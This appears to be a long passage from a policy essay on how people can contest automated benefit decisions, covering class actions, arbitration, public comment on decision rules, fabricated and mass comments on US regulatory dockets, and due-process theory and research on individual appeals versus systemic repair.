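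| 10,000 linked to one payroll company | 32% | $320 | $680 | about $2.2 million |
| All 100,000 refused claimants | 5% | $50 | $950 | about $4.8 million |

The Supreme Court rejected a similar plan in *Dukes*. The lower court would have tested a sample of the women's claims, then used the share that succeeded and the average back pay to calculate what Wal-Mart owed the rest. The justices called this "Trial by Formula" and unanimously held that the company was entitled to defend itself against each claim for back pay.

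Five years later, in *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016), the Court accepted evidence from a sample. More than 3,000 workers at a pork plant in Iowa wanted overtime pay for the minutes they spent putting on and taking off protective gear. Tyson had kept no record of that time. An expert used 744 video observations to estimate averages of 18 minutes a day in one department and about 21 in another. A jury awarded $2.9 million, less than half of what the workers had asked for.

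The Court upheld the award because each worker could have used the same study in an individual lawsuit. They did similar work in the same plant, and the employer should not benefit from its failure to keep records. The women in *Dukes* worked under different managers, so evidence about one woman's treatment was of little use in proving another's claim. Chief Justice John Roberts agreed with the result in *Tyson* but worried about paying the right people, since some workers might not have reached the 40 hours needed for overtime and no one could tell which from the jury's total.

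Under this test, a random sample of matches could help prove that the agency's software confuses people with similar names, because every affected claimant could use that evidence alone, but it could not prove that a particular claimant cares for a relative. The distinction also matters in the Workday case, where applicants may lack individual proof because data on ages and scoring is missing. It is uncertain whether a judge would hold those gaps against Workday, because *Tyson* relied on an employer's legal duty to record working time.

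### Who can bring a case

Many people never get to argue about a common question because US companies often put arbitration clauses in their contracts. These clauses require customers or employees to take disputes to a private arbitrator one at a time. The Supreme Court has generally enforced them since 2011, even where they rule out class actions. Arbitration clauses can also split up a case that has already begun. Healthcare providers brought a proposed class action over software that insurers use to set payments, and in March 2026 a court sent four named plaintiffs' claims against particular insurers to arbitration. In the *Rule 26(f) Report* (2026), the defendants argue that absent class members' claims should go to arbitration too.

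Some companies have regretted these clauses. In 2019, lawyers filed thousands of individual arbitration claims against the delivery company DoorDash, which tried to avoid paying the more than $9 million in fees they would have cost it. In 2020 a judge ordered it to arbitrate with 5,010 couriers and noted the irony that it now preferred a class settlement. When individual claims are cheap to file, they can push a company towards a group remedy that it had tried to forbid. AI makes this tactic cheaper, whether the claims are good or bad.

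In the EU, the Representative Actions Directive, which has applied since June 2023, lets approved consumer organisations sue companies on behalf of consumers for an order to stop a practice, compensation, or both. The directive covers violations of the GDPR and the AI Act, among other laws. Member states can choose whether domestic consumers must opt in or are included unless they opt out, but consumers from other countries must opt in to claim compensation. The organisation needs enough money to bring the case.

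A benefits agency that makes an official decision is not normally a "trader" under the directive, so claimants would have to rely on national law. Dutch law allowed campaign groups to challenge the legislation behind SyRI, a system that combined government data to look for welfare fraud, without showing that it had wrongly accused any particular person. In 2020, a court in The Hague struck down the legislation because it did not adequately protect private life. The government stopped using the system, but the judgment did not return money to any individual.

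### False claims and cheap settlements

A capable adversary gains little from writing a thousand versions of the common argument, because the judge needs to hear it only once. The danger comes later, if members have to fill in a form to receive a share of the money, because AI can produce forms and supporting evidence, such as receipts, for people who do not exist.

Honest members often do not respond, which makes the problem worse. In a 2019 study of US consumer settlements that required a claim, the Federal Trade Commission found a median claims rate of 9%. If 9% of the 3,000 victims of the data match filed claims, an adversary could outnumber their 270 honest claims ten to one by filing 2,700 false ones. If the agency divided $3 million equally among all the claims, more than $2.7 million would go to the adversary.

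People have filed mass claims in other people's names without language models. After the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, a group sought compensation from BP by submitting the names of more than 40,000 supposed fishing workers, many of whom had not agreed to it. In 2016, a jury convicted several people and acquitted the lawyer who had handled the claims.

Robodebt's refunds were much harder to attack in this way because the government knew from its own records whom it had charged and how much they had paid. If the benefits agency had kept its logs, it could do the same for the data match and pay the 3,000 people without asking anyone to file. A carer whose arrangement never appeared in the records would still have to submit evidence, and the agency would have to determine whether it was forged.

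Defendants can also exploit the binding effect of a class settlement, without any forged documents. If several lawyers file competing class actions, the defendant can negotiate with the one willing to accept the least. Once a judge approves that settlement, members who did not opt out usually lose the right to sue over the same matter. An agency or company with good reason to fear one class action might therefore welcome a weaker one. This is why judges have to review the terms and hear objections. But both sides that signed the agreement want it approved, so the judge may depend on an ordinary member to point out its flaws.

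## Can public comment on decision rules survive machine-written submissions?

A class challenge usually begins after a rule has harmed people. Public comment lets anyone object while the rule is still a draft, without having to show that it has affected them.

American lawyers call the procedure notice and comment. An agency publishes a proposed rule and invites "data, views, or arguments" from anyone interested (*Improving the Management of Public Comments in a Digital Age*, The Regulatory Review, 2021). Staff put the comments in a public online file called a docket and consider them before the agency issues the final rule. People who still object can sue, and a court can send the rule back if the agency did not deal properly with an important comment.

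### What the benefits agency would have to publish

A notice that the benefits agency "will use AI to assess claims" would give people little to argue with. A useful draft would state the criteria, such as matching claims with payroll records by name, as well as the approval threshold and the error rates the agency would tolerate. A payroll company could then point out that many people share a name and propose matching dates of birth too. If the agency adopted this change before it began using the system, and the change worked, it would prevent 3,000 wrongful refusals a year.

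The threshold τ contains a judgement about which mistakes are worse. Let *A* be the harm of a wrongful approval, *R* the harm of a wrongful refusal and *p* the probability that a claimant is entitled. Approving the claim has an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*A*, and refusing it has an expected harm of *pR*. Approval is therefore the less harmful choice when

*p* > *A* / (*A* + *R*).

If the agency sets τ at 0.8, it treats a wrongful approval as four times as bad as a wrongful refusal, whether or not any official intended that. Someone who considers a wrongful refusal three times as bad as a wrongful approval would want τ at 0.25. Engineers can't settle that disagreement by improving the model, because it is about values. The public can reasonably expect to discuss it, and a claimant's appeal would not normally reopen it.

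Publishing the criteria also helps people who want to cheat. The agency could withhold some details, such as which discrepancies trigger a fraud check, and still publish the threshold and the error limits, which would do little to help a forger.

American law may not require the agency to seek public comment. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs federal rulemaking, exempts rules about benefits, grants and loans from notice and comment, although some programmes have their own statutes that require it. In 2025 the federal health department ended its 1971 policy of following the procedure for such rules anyway. Even where the procedure applies, officials may regard a threshold as a technical setting in software they bought and never publish it as a rule.

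### Arguments and votes

The Federalist Society, a conservative legal group, introduced a panel on public comments by saying that the public tends to mistake commenting for voting. Regulators, it said, value comments only for technical information.

The legal duty is closer to the regulators' view. In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers* (2015), the US Supreme Court wrote that agencies must consider and respond to significant comments. A guide by the law firm Cultural Heritage Partners (2026) explains that agencies have to answer each distinct argument, not each comment, and need not give an argument more weight because many people made it. A 1973 ruling quoted in *Are Industry Comments The Only Comments That Matter?* held that comments must pass "a threshold requirement of materiality" before an agency has to answer them.

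Two decisions by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) show how little the number of comments can matter. When the FCC proposed to let companies own more of the broadcasters in a local market, it received over a million comments, 99.9% of them opposed, and kept to its position. Years later, it opened a band of radio frequencies to new uses, and broadcasters asked it to reserve a small part of the band for licensed mobile users. The D.C. Circuit (2021), a federal appeals court that hears many challenges to agency rules, upheld the rest of the FCC's order but sent this issue back to the agency because it had not adequately answered the broadcasters' request.

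The same court ruled against the Department of Energy over an efficiency rule for commercial boilers. The department had twice failed to adequately answer comments that challenged a key assumption in its analysis. The D.C. Circuit (2023) also held that the department should have invited comments again when it relied on new literature and evidence. By the same reasoning, a benefits agency that defended its threshold with a new study of errors might have to publish the study and let people respond.

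A million copies of one letter should therefore count as one argument. In *Should Mass Comments Count?*, the legal scholar Nina Mendelson agreed that rulemaking is not a vote, but argued that agencies should still pay attention to large numbers of comments. Mass comments can alert officials to public values, strong resistance or a widespread misunderstanding, and might prompt them to investigate public opinion more systematically.

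That seems right for questions such as the relative harm of the two kinds of error. But people choose whether to comment, so the agency would learn more from a survey. A random sample of 1,000 adults would estimate the share of all adults who hold a view to within about three percentage points, and an adversary could not add people to the sample.

### Inflated numbers

The best-known fabrication of public comments happened in 2017, before ChatGPT was released. The FCC was about to repeal its net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. It received more than 22 million comments, and nearly 18 million were fake, according to an investigation reported by Arbel (2021) in *New York Attorney General*.

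Both sides benefited from fake comments. A 19-year-old in California submitted more than 7.7 million in favour of net neutrality, and the investigators could not trace another 1.6 million on the same side. An industry group called Broadband for America spent $4.2 million, or about 50 cents per fake comment, on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million of them for the repeal. Its contractors took names and addresses they already held and said those people had agreed to take part. One used data stolen in a breach. Internal documents showed that the campaign was meant to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover". The investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies directly knew of the fraud, but three of the contractors agreed to pay $4.4 million.

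The FCC repealed the rules, but it had no duty to follow the majority of comments, real or fake, so the campaign may have affected only how the decision looked. Either way, the contractors harmed the people whose names they used.

Until September 2026, a single comment could inflate the public comment count on Regulations.gov, the website where most US agencies collect comments. The form asked people who attached a file how many people or entities the file represented, then added their answer to the count without checking it. In July, Haddad and Marcum (2026) described a test of this in *No, There Aren't 500,000 Comments on OMB's Proposed Reg*. They submitted one comment on a notice about wilderness land that had received 310 comments, and entered 999,999, the largest number the form accepted. By the next day the count exceeded a million.

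Haddad and Marcum had become suspicious because of a rule proposed by the White House budget office, which would let political appointees decide which research the government funds. McKenzie (2026), writing for a science policy news service, reported 496,769 comments when the comment period closed, and other news outlets also reported about half a million. The website eventually posted about 164,000. Haddad and Marcum's guess in July, that the true number was close to the roughly 50,000 comments posted by then, was much too low.

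The table shows some of the gaps they later found, as Marcum and Haddad (2026) report in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*.

| Docket | Comments received | Comments posted |
|---|---|---|
| Wilderness land notice (their test) | 1,037,743 | 4,477 |
| Maintenance order for one Airbus Canada model | 656,575 | 4 |
| Research grant rule | 496,606 | 164,654 |
| Protected waters rule | 121,798 | 2,095 |
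| Copyright Office payment rule | 91,510 | 0 |

A gap between the number of comments counted and the number posted does not prove cheating. The Environmental Protection Agency often posts one letter to represent thousands of identical ones, which probably explains most of the gap for the waters rule. Some of the 332,000 unposted comments on research grants may also represent real people who signed a petition, since the form asked how many had signed. It is much harder to think of an innocent reason for 656,575 comments on an aircraft maintenance order. In a random sample of 300 proposed rules, the two counts roughly matched for most rules.

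The false count also overstated public interest in the grant rule, but the opposition to it was real. An analysis published by Tech Policy Press found that, of roughly 51,000 comments posted by 9 July, 94% opposed the rule and about 16% were form letters. Organised campaigns accounted for almost all of the supportive comments but only about one in eight of the opposing ones.

The General Services Administration, which runs the website, removed the question from the form on 4 September 2026. On 10 September it changed the description of the comment count to clarify that the total includes unpublished comments. It did not correct the old counts, so the wilderness notice still appears to have received more than a million comments.

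With the question removed, a petition with 100,000 signatures adds only one to the public count. A reader had warned Haddad and Marcum in July that if organisations can raise the count only through separate comments, they will tell their supporters to send them. The reader had audited bulk submissions from 2005 to 2020, found no inflated numbers from legitimate organisations, and proposed letting only identified organisations upload bulk submissions. Encouraging separate comments also works against a 2021 recommendation from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. Next TV's *FCC Gets Federal Direction on Handling Bogus, Mass Comments* reports that ACUS recommended that agencies "welcome" identical comments as one comment with many signatures.

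### When every comment makes a different point

Even without inflated counts, agencies have far more to read than they used to. Published comments on US rules rose from an average of about 46,000 a year in 2000–2007 to 1.52 million a year in 2016–2025, according to *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026). Agencies did not open more dockets over that time. A few controversial dockets drew most of the additional comments, and much of the growth came before language models were widely available.

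Agencies can handle copies fairly easily. If the benefits agency receives a million copies of one letter, software can remove the duplicates and a lawyer can write one answer. A language model makes this harder by wording the same argument in a million different ways. The software then has to recognise meaning instead of matching text, but the agency still needs to answer the argument only once.

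Distinct arguments take the agency much more time to handle. Suppose an adversary has a model write 10,000 comments, each with a different objection to the draft rule. If staff need 15 minutes to decide whether each objection is material, this review will take 2,500 hours. If 2% are material and each takes five hours to investigate and answer, staff will need another 1,000 hours.

The adversary may need the agency to answer only one material point inadequately. Suppose staff have an independent 1% chance of doing so on each point. With 20 material points, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. With 200, it is about 87%.

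Most such failures would not overturn the rule. Someone has to sue, the court has to consider the point important, and it may ask only for a better explanation, as it did with the FCC. A rule about one data match also has a limited number of serious flaws. Many of the 10,000 objections would be variations that the agency could answer together, and if 200 were material, the draft should probably be sent back.

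Delay alone may be enough for some adversaries, however. If the draft rule would replace the faulty data match, the contractor that supplied the match might prefer to keep it in use, and every year of delay would mean another 3,000 wrongful refusals. An adversary could also invent evidence, such as a study of payroll errors. If the agency relied on that study, it could write a bad rule that affected everyone, so staff should ask for the data behind any study that might change the outcome.

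*How to Legally Sabotage Administrative Deregulation* (Human Consequences, 2026) already tells opponents of deregulation to flood dockets with substantive points, including data and personal experience, and describes a good comment as a "legal landmine". Public comment is supposed to work this way if the facts submitted are true. The advice doesn't mention AI, but a language model would let one person follow it thousands of times.

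### How authorities have responded

The 2021 ACUS recommendation covered mass comments, computer-generated comments and comments in other people's names. It suggested tools such as software that removes duplicates and tests meant to tell people from bots. Schmitz and colleagues cite research showing that those tests no longer reliably identify human visitors.

ACUS did not try to settle whether mass or computer-generated comments have value, because it expected agencies to keep receiving them either way. Some of the people it consulted wanted to discourage mass campaigns altogether. Others thought that even a bot's comment could help, such as by finding broken links and incorrect legal citations in a draft, according to The Regulatory Review. The second view is consistent with the duty to answer arguments, because an agency should fix a citation to the wrong statute even if a program reported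 the error.

Authorities in Germany and Japan have been blunter, dismissing consultation responses in batches. Schmitz and colleagues include both among their cases of possible flooding with submissions. The German case involved environmental impact assessments and the Japanese case a national energy plan. Japanese authorities also blocked some submissions by IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. An organised campaign can easily change its address, and people who share a connection with a spammer may be blocked.

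An authority can reasonably dismiss a batch of comments if they all make the same point and it answers that point. Dismissing a batch is much riskier if officials grouped the comments because they looked machine-written, since the only useful one might be from a carer who used a chatbot to describe a gap in the form.

Other governments use AI to read the comments. EconoTimes reported that Consult, a British government tool, had saved £200,000 and 2,418 staff hours over three consultations. Those savings do not show whether the tool found everything that mattered, and overall accuracy can be a misleading test of that. If three of 50,000 comments describe the unusual care arrangement and the tool files them under "income rules", the agency would overlook the arrangement even if the tool sorted every other comment correctly and was therefore more than 99.99% accurate.

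Some AI tools sort comments by sentiment, which is useful for counting votes, but an agency has to answer arguments. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) reports that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to judge whether each commenter supports a proposed rule, and that the Department of Transportation uses AI agents to categorise comments and detect their sentiment. British authorities have used AI in a similar way on comments about local planning. Former US officials warned that courts might overturn rules made with such tools, because agencies must give reasons for their decisions and it is often impossible to explain how an AI system reached its conclusions.

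A safer arrangement would use the software to group comments with similar arguments and show staff the comments that fit no group. Staff could also read a random sample from each group to check for points the software missed, and the agency could plant a few test comments with unusual arguments to measure how many the software finds.

ACUS is studying how agencies process comments, including their use of AI. It began looking for consultants in April 2026. PRIA's *Gov Wants Tips on Faster App Decisions* (2026) lists a request for public comments on the subject that closes on 28 December. The consultants are to present their work at a meeting of ACUS's full membership in December 2027 or June 2028, according to Yale Journal on Regulation's *ACUS Update* (2026).

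### Who can use this channel

Commenters have to know that a draft exists and understand it well enough to find a flaw. The 3,000 people who would wrongly be refused because of the data match have no reason to read a notice about payroll records, because nothing has happened to them yet. Companies, trade associations and charities are more likely to follow such notices and to have staff who can answer them. The successful challengers in the boiler case were trade associations and gas utilities.

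AI could narrow that gap. A claimant could ask a chatbot whether a draft rule would affect someone with two part-time jobs and get help explaining the problem. An agency that discouraged all machine-written comments would lose comments from some of the people it hears from least.

Shapiro's *When Will They Listen?* found that US agencies respond quite readily to requests for clarification but are less likely to change the substance of a rule. They are least likely to make changes when commenters challenge the legal basis of a high-profile rule. A request to add a box to the benefits form is therefore more likely to succeed than an argument that the agency has no right to use the software.

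Because a comment concerns the rule, the agency can answer it without deciding anyone's claim again. A claimant who was refused a benefit last year because of a stranger's wages could submit a comment that the agency adopts and still not receive the benefit.

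## What does a wrongly refused person lose?

Suppose the benefits agency replaces individual appeals with systemic contestation, and it works as well as anyone could hope. An audit exposes the faulty data match, engineers fix it, and caseworkers reconsider every claim it affected. The 3,000 people wrongly refused because of a stranger's wages get their money, but the other 2,000 wrongly refused people get nothing because nobody looks at their cases again.

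### The money

The agency's figures would look good. Total errors of both kinds fall from 9,000 to 6,000, so the system is right 98% of the time instead of 97%, and about 2% of refusals are wrong instead of 5%. If officials had set a target of 3%, they would have met it.

An overall error rate does not show who the remaining errors affect. Suppose 50 of the 2,000 are carers whose arrangement the form leaves out, and the system refuses all of them. The error rate for these carers is 100%, but an audit of 1,825 refusals would probably include at most one of them.

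How much the 2,000 wrongly refused people lose depends on how many of them would have appealed. Reviewers who reverse 80% of the wrongful refusals they review would have corrected 1,600 if everyone had appealed, but only 320 if one in five had.

The agency could still correct all 50 carers' refusals together if someone told it about the gap in the form. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, which gives recommendations from a workshop of US officials, technology companies, researchers and advocates, notes that a challenge to one decision can uncover a systemic error. A carer could still complain, but would have less reason to if the complaint could not lead to a payment.

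### A hearing for unrecorded facts

A woman in a district near Chennai, India, could not get the card that entitles widows to benefits because her husband had disappeared and she had no death certificate. Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Contestability on the Margins*, report that the head of the district administration repeatedly refused her and several others in the same position. They got their cards when they went to the office as a group and drew press attention.

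No algorithm was involved, but an automated system with a field for a death certificate and none for a disappearance would have the same difficulty. An auditor who checked her case against the rule would probably call the refusal correct, because seeing the problem required hearing her story and asking what the rule was for.

Lawfare therefore recommends that people be able to present any fact relevant to the legal standard, even if the automated process did not consider it. If the law grants a benefit for "medical necessity", for example, a person should be able to prove that necessity with factors that are not in the software.

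The value of a hearing depends on the kind of fact in dispute. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required an in-person hearing before a state cut off welfare payments. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it decided that the government could stop disability benefits without first holding one. One reason was that disability decisions normally rest on doctors' reports, which a person can answer in writing, while welfare decisions more often depend on whether an official believes someone.

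The claimant with a stranger's wages on file is closer to the disability case, while the carer is closer to the welfare case because they may have only their own account to offer. So the people who most need a hearing are often those whose accounts the agency finds hardest to check.

### Time

George Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 he said in a questionnaire that his condition had not improved, but the state agency decided from medical reports that he was no longer disabled. He replied that the agency had misdescribed one of his conditions, but it stopped his benefits anyway. He could still have a full hearing later, and if he won, the government would pay him all the benefits he had missed.

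The Supreme Court accepted that he had at least a plausible argument that back pay could not repair all the harm, and let him sue before finishing the agency's appeals. But it held that the agency could stop his benefits before giving him a hearing. In the words of *Goldberg*, a person wrongly cut off from welfare might lose "the very means by which to live while he waits", but disability benefits did not depend on financial need.

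The wait for a decision after a hearing was more than a year. Justice William Brennan pointed out in dissent that the Eldridges had lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and that the whole family was sleeping in one bed. Payment for the missing months would not have returned the house. Similarly, a patient who needed rehabilitation after a fall may gain little from a settlement years later.

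Systemic correction can take much longer than a year. The Australian government promised refunds about four years after Robodebt began, and MiDAS's victims waited more than eight years for a settlement that paid compensation. But a regular audit could be faster. If the faulty match causes wrongful refusals evenly through the year, and the agency needs two months after the year ends to find the fault and pay everyone, the average victim waits about eight months. Cases closed by the British social security tribunal in spring 2026 had taken roughly as long, at an average of 37 weeks.

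So people lose speed only if the appeal they give up would have been quick. They also lose the chance to say their case is urgent. A tribunal can move someone with an eviction notice to the front of the queue, but an auditor drawing a random sample does not know who is about to be evicted.

### An answer

Even if audits and repairs could correct as many errors as appeals, just as quickly, a refused person might still lose something. That depends on why the state owes people a procedure.

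In *Mathews*, the Supreme Court named three factors to weigh. They are the private interest at stake, the risk of a wrongful decision under the existing procedure together with the probable value of further safeguards, and the government's interest, including cost. The Court gave no formula, but a simple reading treats a safeguard as worthwhile when

*Δ* × *H* > *C*,

where *Δ* is the amount by which it reduces the chance of a wrongful refusal, *H* is the harm of one, and *C* is the cost per case.

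After the repair, 2,000 of the benefits agency's 97,000 refusals are wrong. If only those 2,000 people appeal, each $200 review has an 80% chance of correcting an error, so reviews are worthwhile if a wrongful refusal does more than $250 of harm. If all 97,000 appeal, each review has only a 1.6% chance of correcting an error, and the harm has to exceed about $12,000. False reversals would raise that figure. On this reading, the carer could be owed a review one year and not the next because thousands of other people had started using chatbots to appeal, even though the carer's own case had not changed.

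*Mathews* offers little support to an agency that wants to replace all hearings with audits. The Supreme Court repeated that some form of hearing is required before a decision to take away a person's property becomes final, and property includes a benefit the person already receives. The agency had given Eldridge reasons, a summary of the evidence and a chance to reply before it stopped his payments, and he could have a full hearing afterwards. The only dispute was whether the full hearing had to come first. The Court has never settled whether first-time applicants have the same constitutional protection.

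Jerry Mashaw, a scholar of administrative law, criticised the *Mathews* test in 1976 for counting little besides accuracy and cost. He later developed a theory of due process based on dignity, in which a procedure can wrong people by excluding them or giving them no reasons they can understand, even if it reaches the right result. Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher, makes a similar argument about law in general. He writes that applying a rule to a person differs from deciding what to do about a dilapidated house, because a person has a point of view and can explain themselves.

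This argument does not depend on the error rate. It explains why a victim of the data match might still feel wronged if the money arrived eight months later without an explanation. It also applies to the 95,000 people the agency correctly refused, because they too are owed reasons and a chance to respond.

That breadth makes the argument hard to apply. It leaves open whether a person is owed an hour with an official, a careful letter or an answer from a chatbot. An agency could also hear everyone politely and never change a decision, which may not respect them at all. And dignity doesn't seem to entitle someone to seven attempts, or to protect a person who knowingly submitted a forged letter. At most it seems to support one honest opportunity to be heard, with a real answer.

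Ronald Dworkin took a position between the two in his essay *Principle, Policy, Procedure* (1981). He distinguished the bare harm of a mistaken decision, such as lost money or liberty, from its moral harm, which is the injustice of suffering that loss when one was entitled not to. He argued that people have a right to procedures that give moral harm its proper weight and weigh it equally for everyone, but not to the most accurate procedure money could buy, because a society has other things to pay for.

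Dworkin's demand for consistency applies to how the agency spends money on corrections. If the data match affected 4,000 refused claims, deciding them all again costs $800,000, or about $267 for each of the 3,000 errors corrected. If the agency pays that, it cannot consistently object to spending $250 to correct a carer's refusal. If a flood of appeals raises the cost of correcting the carer's refusal to $12,000, the agency could decline to pay without treating the injustice to the carer as less important, as long as it would also decline to spend $12,000 on a victim of the data match.

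Dworkin's view would therefore allow an agency to give up individual appeals if the flood of them were severe enough, but not merely because audits are more convenient. An agency that took moral harm seriously would first try to reduce the burden of hearing appeals, for example by requiring a refundable deposit or limiting the number of attempts.

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) is about whether people accept the authority of AI systems, which is a separate question from what they are owed. Abiri argues that accuracy alone does not secure acceptance, and that people may resist a system that works well if they cannot see who made the rules, understand the reasons or get a credible second look. Where a system cannot explain each decision in detail, Abiri would accept published principles, a short letter in plain language and a predictable way to contest the result. Audits can improve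 accuracy, but by themselves they would not give a refused claimant any of these.

### Experiments on being heard

In a 1990 experiment, Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested whether people value being heard even when it changes nothing. They set students a goal for a work task. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenters decided on the goal, some only afterwards, when it was too late to matter, and some not at all. Students who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still rated it fairer than those who never spoke did. The feeling of having some control explained only part of the effect.

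This supports the idea that people want more from a hearing than a better result. It should also worry anyone who wants hearings to protect people, because it suggests an agency could make claimants feel better by inviting opinions it has already decided to ignore. The stakes, though, were much lower for a student given an unwelcome target than they are for a claimant who cannot pay the rent.

Later experiments with algorithms have produced mixed results. *Fair and Responsible AI* (2021) describes a study in which people considered an algorithm's division of goods among a group fairer when they could correct or appeal it. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) summarises research in which people considered a procedure fairer when they could contest the decision, but human oversight had no detectable effect. The people affected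 may therefore not regard an official's sign-off on the software's decisions as a substitute for an appeal.

In *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) ran a large online experiment comparing several ways of appealing a social media platform's automated moderation decisions with having no appeal. None of the appeal designs made the decisions seem fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or gave people a greater feeling of control. In their written appeals, participants objected to the decision itself, the use of automation, the purpose of moderation and the inconsistency of the whole system.

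The paper's title suggests one explanation, which is that people may value a hearing only if they think the listener might be persuaded. Many users had probably stopped expecting that of Facebook. This fits older research cited in *Fair and Responsible AI*, in which people thought an appeal was less fair if the original decision-maker heard it. The 2020 experiment shows that adding an appeal form does not by itself make people feel fairly treated. But it did not establish why the appeals failed, and a benefits tribunal independent of the agency might do better.

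### What people ask for

Interviews give a better idea of what a useful appeal would contain. For *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes to tourists. Each received an invented letter in which their city accused them of renting illegally, warned of a fine of up to €21,750, and said it had used AI in its investigation. The scenario was based on a system that Amsterdam had designed but not deployed.

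All 21 interviewees first wanted to know why the system had picked them out. The researchers showed them a typical technical explanation, which gave a score to each feature, such as the street or the floor area. The interviewees found it little use because it did not identify what they had done wrong. One said, "Tell me the things I have actually missed."

They generally wanted a person to review their case, and expected a person to handle unclear situations better. Many also wanted an independent third party who understood both the law and the technology. Most cared more about clearing up their own case than about how the system worked. Some began to question the system when they imagined it had wrongly accused them of renting out a home, because that would be hard to disprove. They thought challenging the system itself would be more practical if several people did it together.

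These preferences match the two kinds of error quite well. People wanted to contest mistakes about their own facts individually and faults in the system collectively, and they did not treat collective challenges as a replacement for individual ones.

But they also resented having to contest anything. They generally agreed that correcting the AI's mistakes should not be their job, and a few wanted compensation for the time it would take. One suggested that officials should contest the system themselves before sending a letter. Even a successful appeal cannot fully resolve this complaint, which is a reason to reduce errors and repair the system.

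The sample was small, and everyone in it had a university degree. Participants were reacting to a letter they knew was fictional, and a few admitted they would not normally have read the information about the system. People who depend on the benefit, or who have trouble reading an official letter, might want different things.

Karusala and colleagues studied people closer to that position, interviewing applicants, advocates and officials in two places. Near Chennai, members of the Irula, a historically marginalised Indigenous community, were applying for title to land. Around Boston, people on low incomes were applying for, or trying to keep, public housing or help with rent. No algorithms made these decisions, although governments are developing some for similar purposes.

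In both places, few people could use their rights without help. Irula applicants lost wages when they travelled to government offices, and officials sometimes denied receiving their applications. Advocates kept dated copies and asked for a signature at every visit. In Boston, applicants generally had ten days to answer a letter from the housing authority, even if they were staying in a shelter where they seldom saw their post.

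One woman in the Boston study, an immigrant from El Salvador, won an appeal with the help of a case manager. She later said she still did not understand why the authority had refused her, so she probably never got an explanation. She also said she would not appeal again because she did not want to bother anyone.

Another woman knew she had no legal defence when the authority ended her rent assistance. She still wished she had had an advocate at the hearing, because then, she said, "I would've at least left with my dignity and my self worth." This is good evidence for the dignity argument, since she wanted an advocate for a reason other than changing the result. It also shows that a hearing can take away a person's dignity. Karusala and colleagues observe that appeals can turn into an examination of a person's character and whether they deserve help.

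A chatbot could do some of an advocate's work, such as explaining a letter or finding the right legal term. One lawyer told the researchers that people often don't say that their request is for a disability adjustment, and that officials don't always ask. But a chatbot cannot sit beside a frightened person at a hearing or persuade an official to take their call.

### When an appeal protects nobody

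All of these losses are smaller if the appeal was not much use to begin with. In Medicare Advantage, patients left nearly nine out of ten denials unchallenged, and a flood of appeals could make reviews of the rest slower and more careless. A person who waits a year for a six-minute review gains little from the right to appeal.

Mashaw made a version of this argument two years before *Mathews*, in *The Management Side of Due Process* (1974). He argued that hearings could not ensure accurate and timely decisions on welfare claims, because too few people appealed and agencies learned too little from the results. He wanted the law to require agencies to check and improve the quality of all their decisions. Mashaw also defended the dignity of the individual claimant, so his argument is hard to dismiss as indifference to people's rights.

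Facebook once required people to use their real names, and its software repeatedly suspended Native Americans with surnames such as Lone Hill or Brown Eyes. Many appealed. *Contestability For Content Moderation* (Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) reports that Lance Brown Eyes got his name back, but the software stayed the same and continued to affect others. Facebook changed its process only after the community went to the press.

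Appeals can also be unequal. Two claimants may both have the same stranger's wages wrongly on file, but only one may have a case manager, a confident way of speaking or a day off work. In the Boston study, a lawyer said that unrepresented people tend to apologise and promise the problem will not happen again, while a lawyer would present a treatment plan that satisfies the authority. Systemic repair treats both claimants alike, whether or not they complain.

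Appeals correct 800 errors if one in five wrongly refused people appeals, while repairing the match and deciding its cases again corrects 3,000. An agency that could afford only one would help far more people by repairing the match.

Money spent on appeals could also have gone to claimants. In his *Mathews* opinion, Justice Lewis Powell warned that the cost of protecting people who turn out to be undeserving may come "out of the pockets of the deserving". If all 97,000 people appealed after the repair, the reviews would cost $19.4 million, enough to pay the $1,000 benefit to 19,400 people.

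But the agency may be able to do both. If it repaired the match and kept appeals, and one in five of the other 2,000 wrongly refused people appealed, it would correct 3,320 errors, 320 of them through appeals. Without a flood, reviewing the 400 appeals from this group would cost only $80,000. Low use therefore justifies repairing the system and helping more people to appeal, but it is a poor reason to abolish appeals. A flood is a better reason to abolish them, because it makes the same 320 corrections much more expensive.

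Equality is not a decisive reason to prefer systemic repair either, because repair alone gives people with a common problem a good chance of correction and people with an unusual one almost none, however strong their claims. The carer and the woman with the missing husband were refused because their circumstances did not fit the form, and an agency that corrects only the errors it can find in bulk would miss them again for much the same reason.

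## Which designs combine individual relief with systemic correction?

An agency can fix a fault that affects many cases and still hear individual appeals, such as one from a carer whose arrangement doesn't fit the form, but it has to decide how to use its reviewers' time. It could reopen every case affected by a known fault, allow each verified person one appeal per decision, reserve full appeals for the most serious decisions, or choose appeals for review at random.

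### Reopening every affected case

Under cohort reopening, when an agency discovers a fault, it decides all affected cases again without waiting for anyone to apply. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) did this for state pensions on a very large scale.

The fault came from a manual process, not AI. Caseworkers had to set reminders to review a pension when, for example, the pensioner turned 80 or their spouse reached pension age. Some forgot, and the department put new claims ahead of old reminders. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the underpayment of State Pension* (2021) estimated that 134,000 pensioners had been underpaid, with underpayments dating back to 1985.

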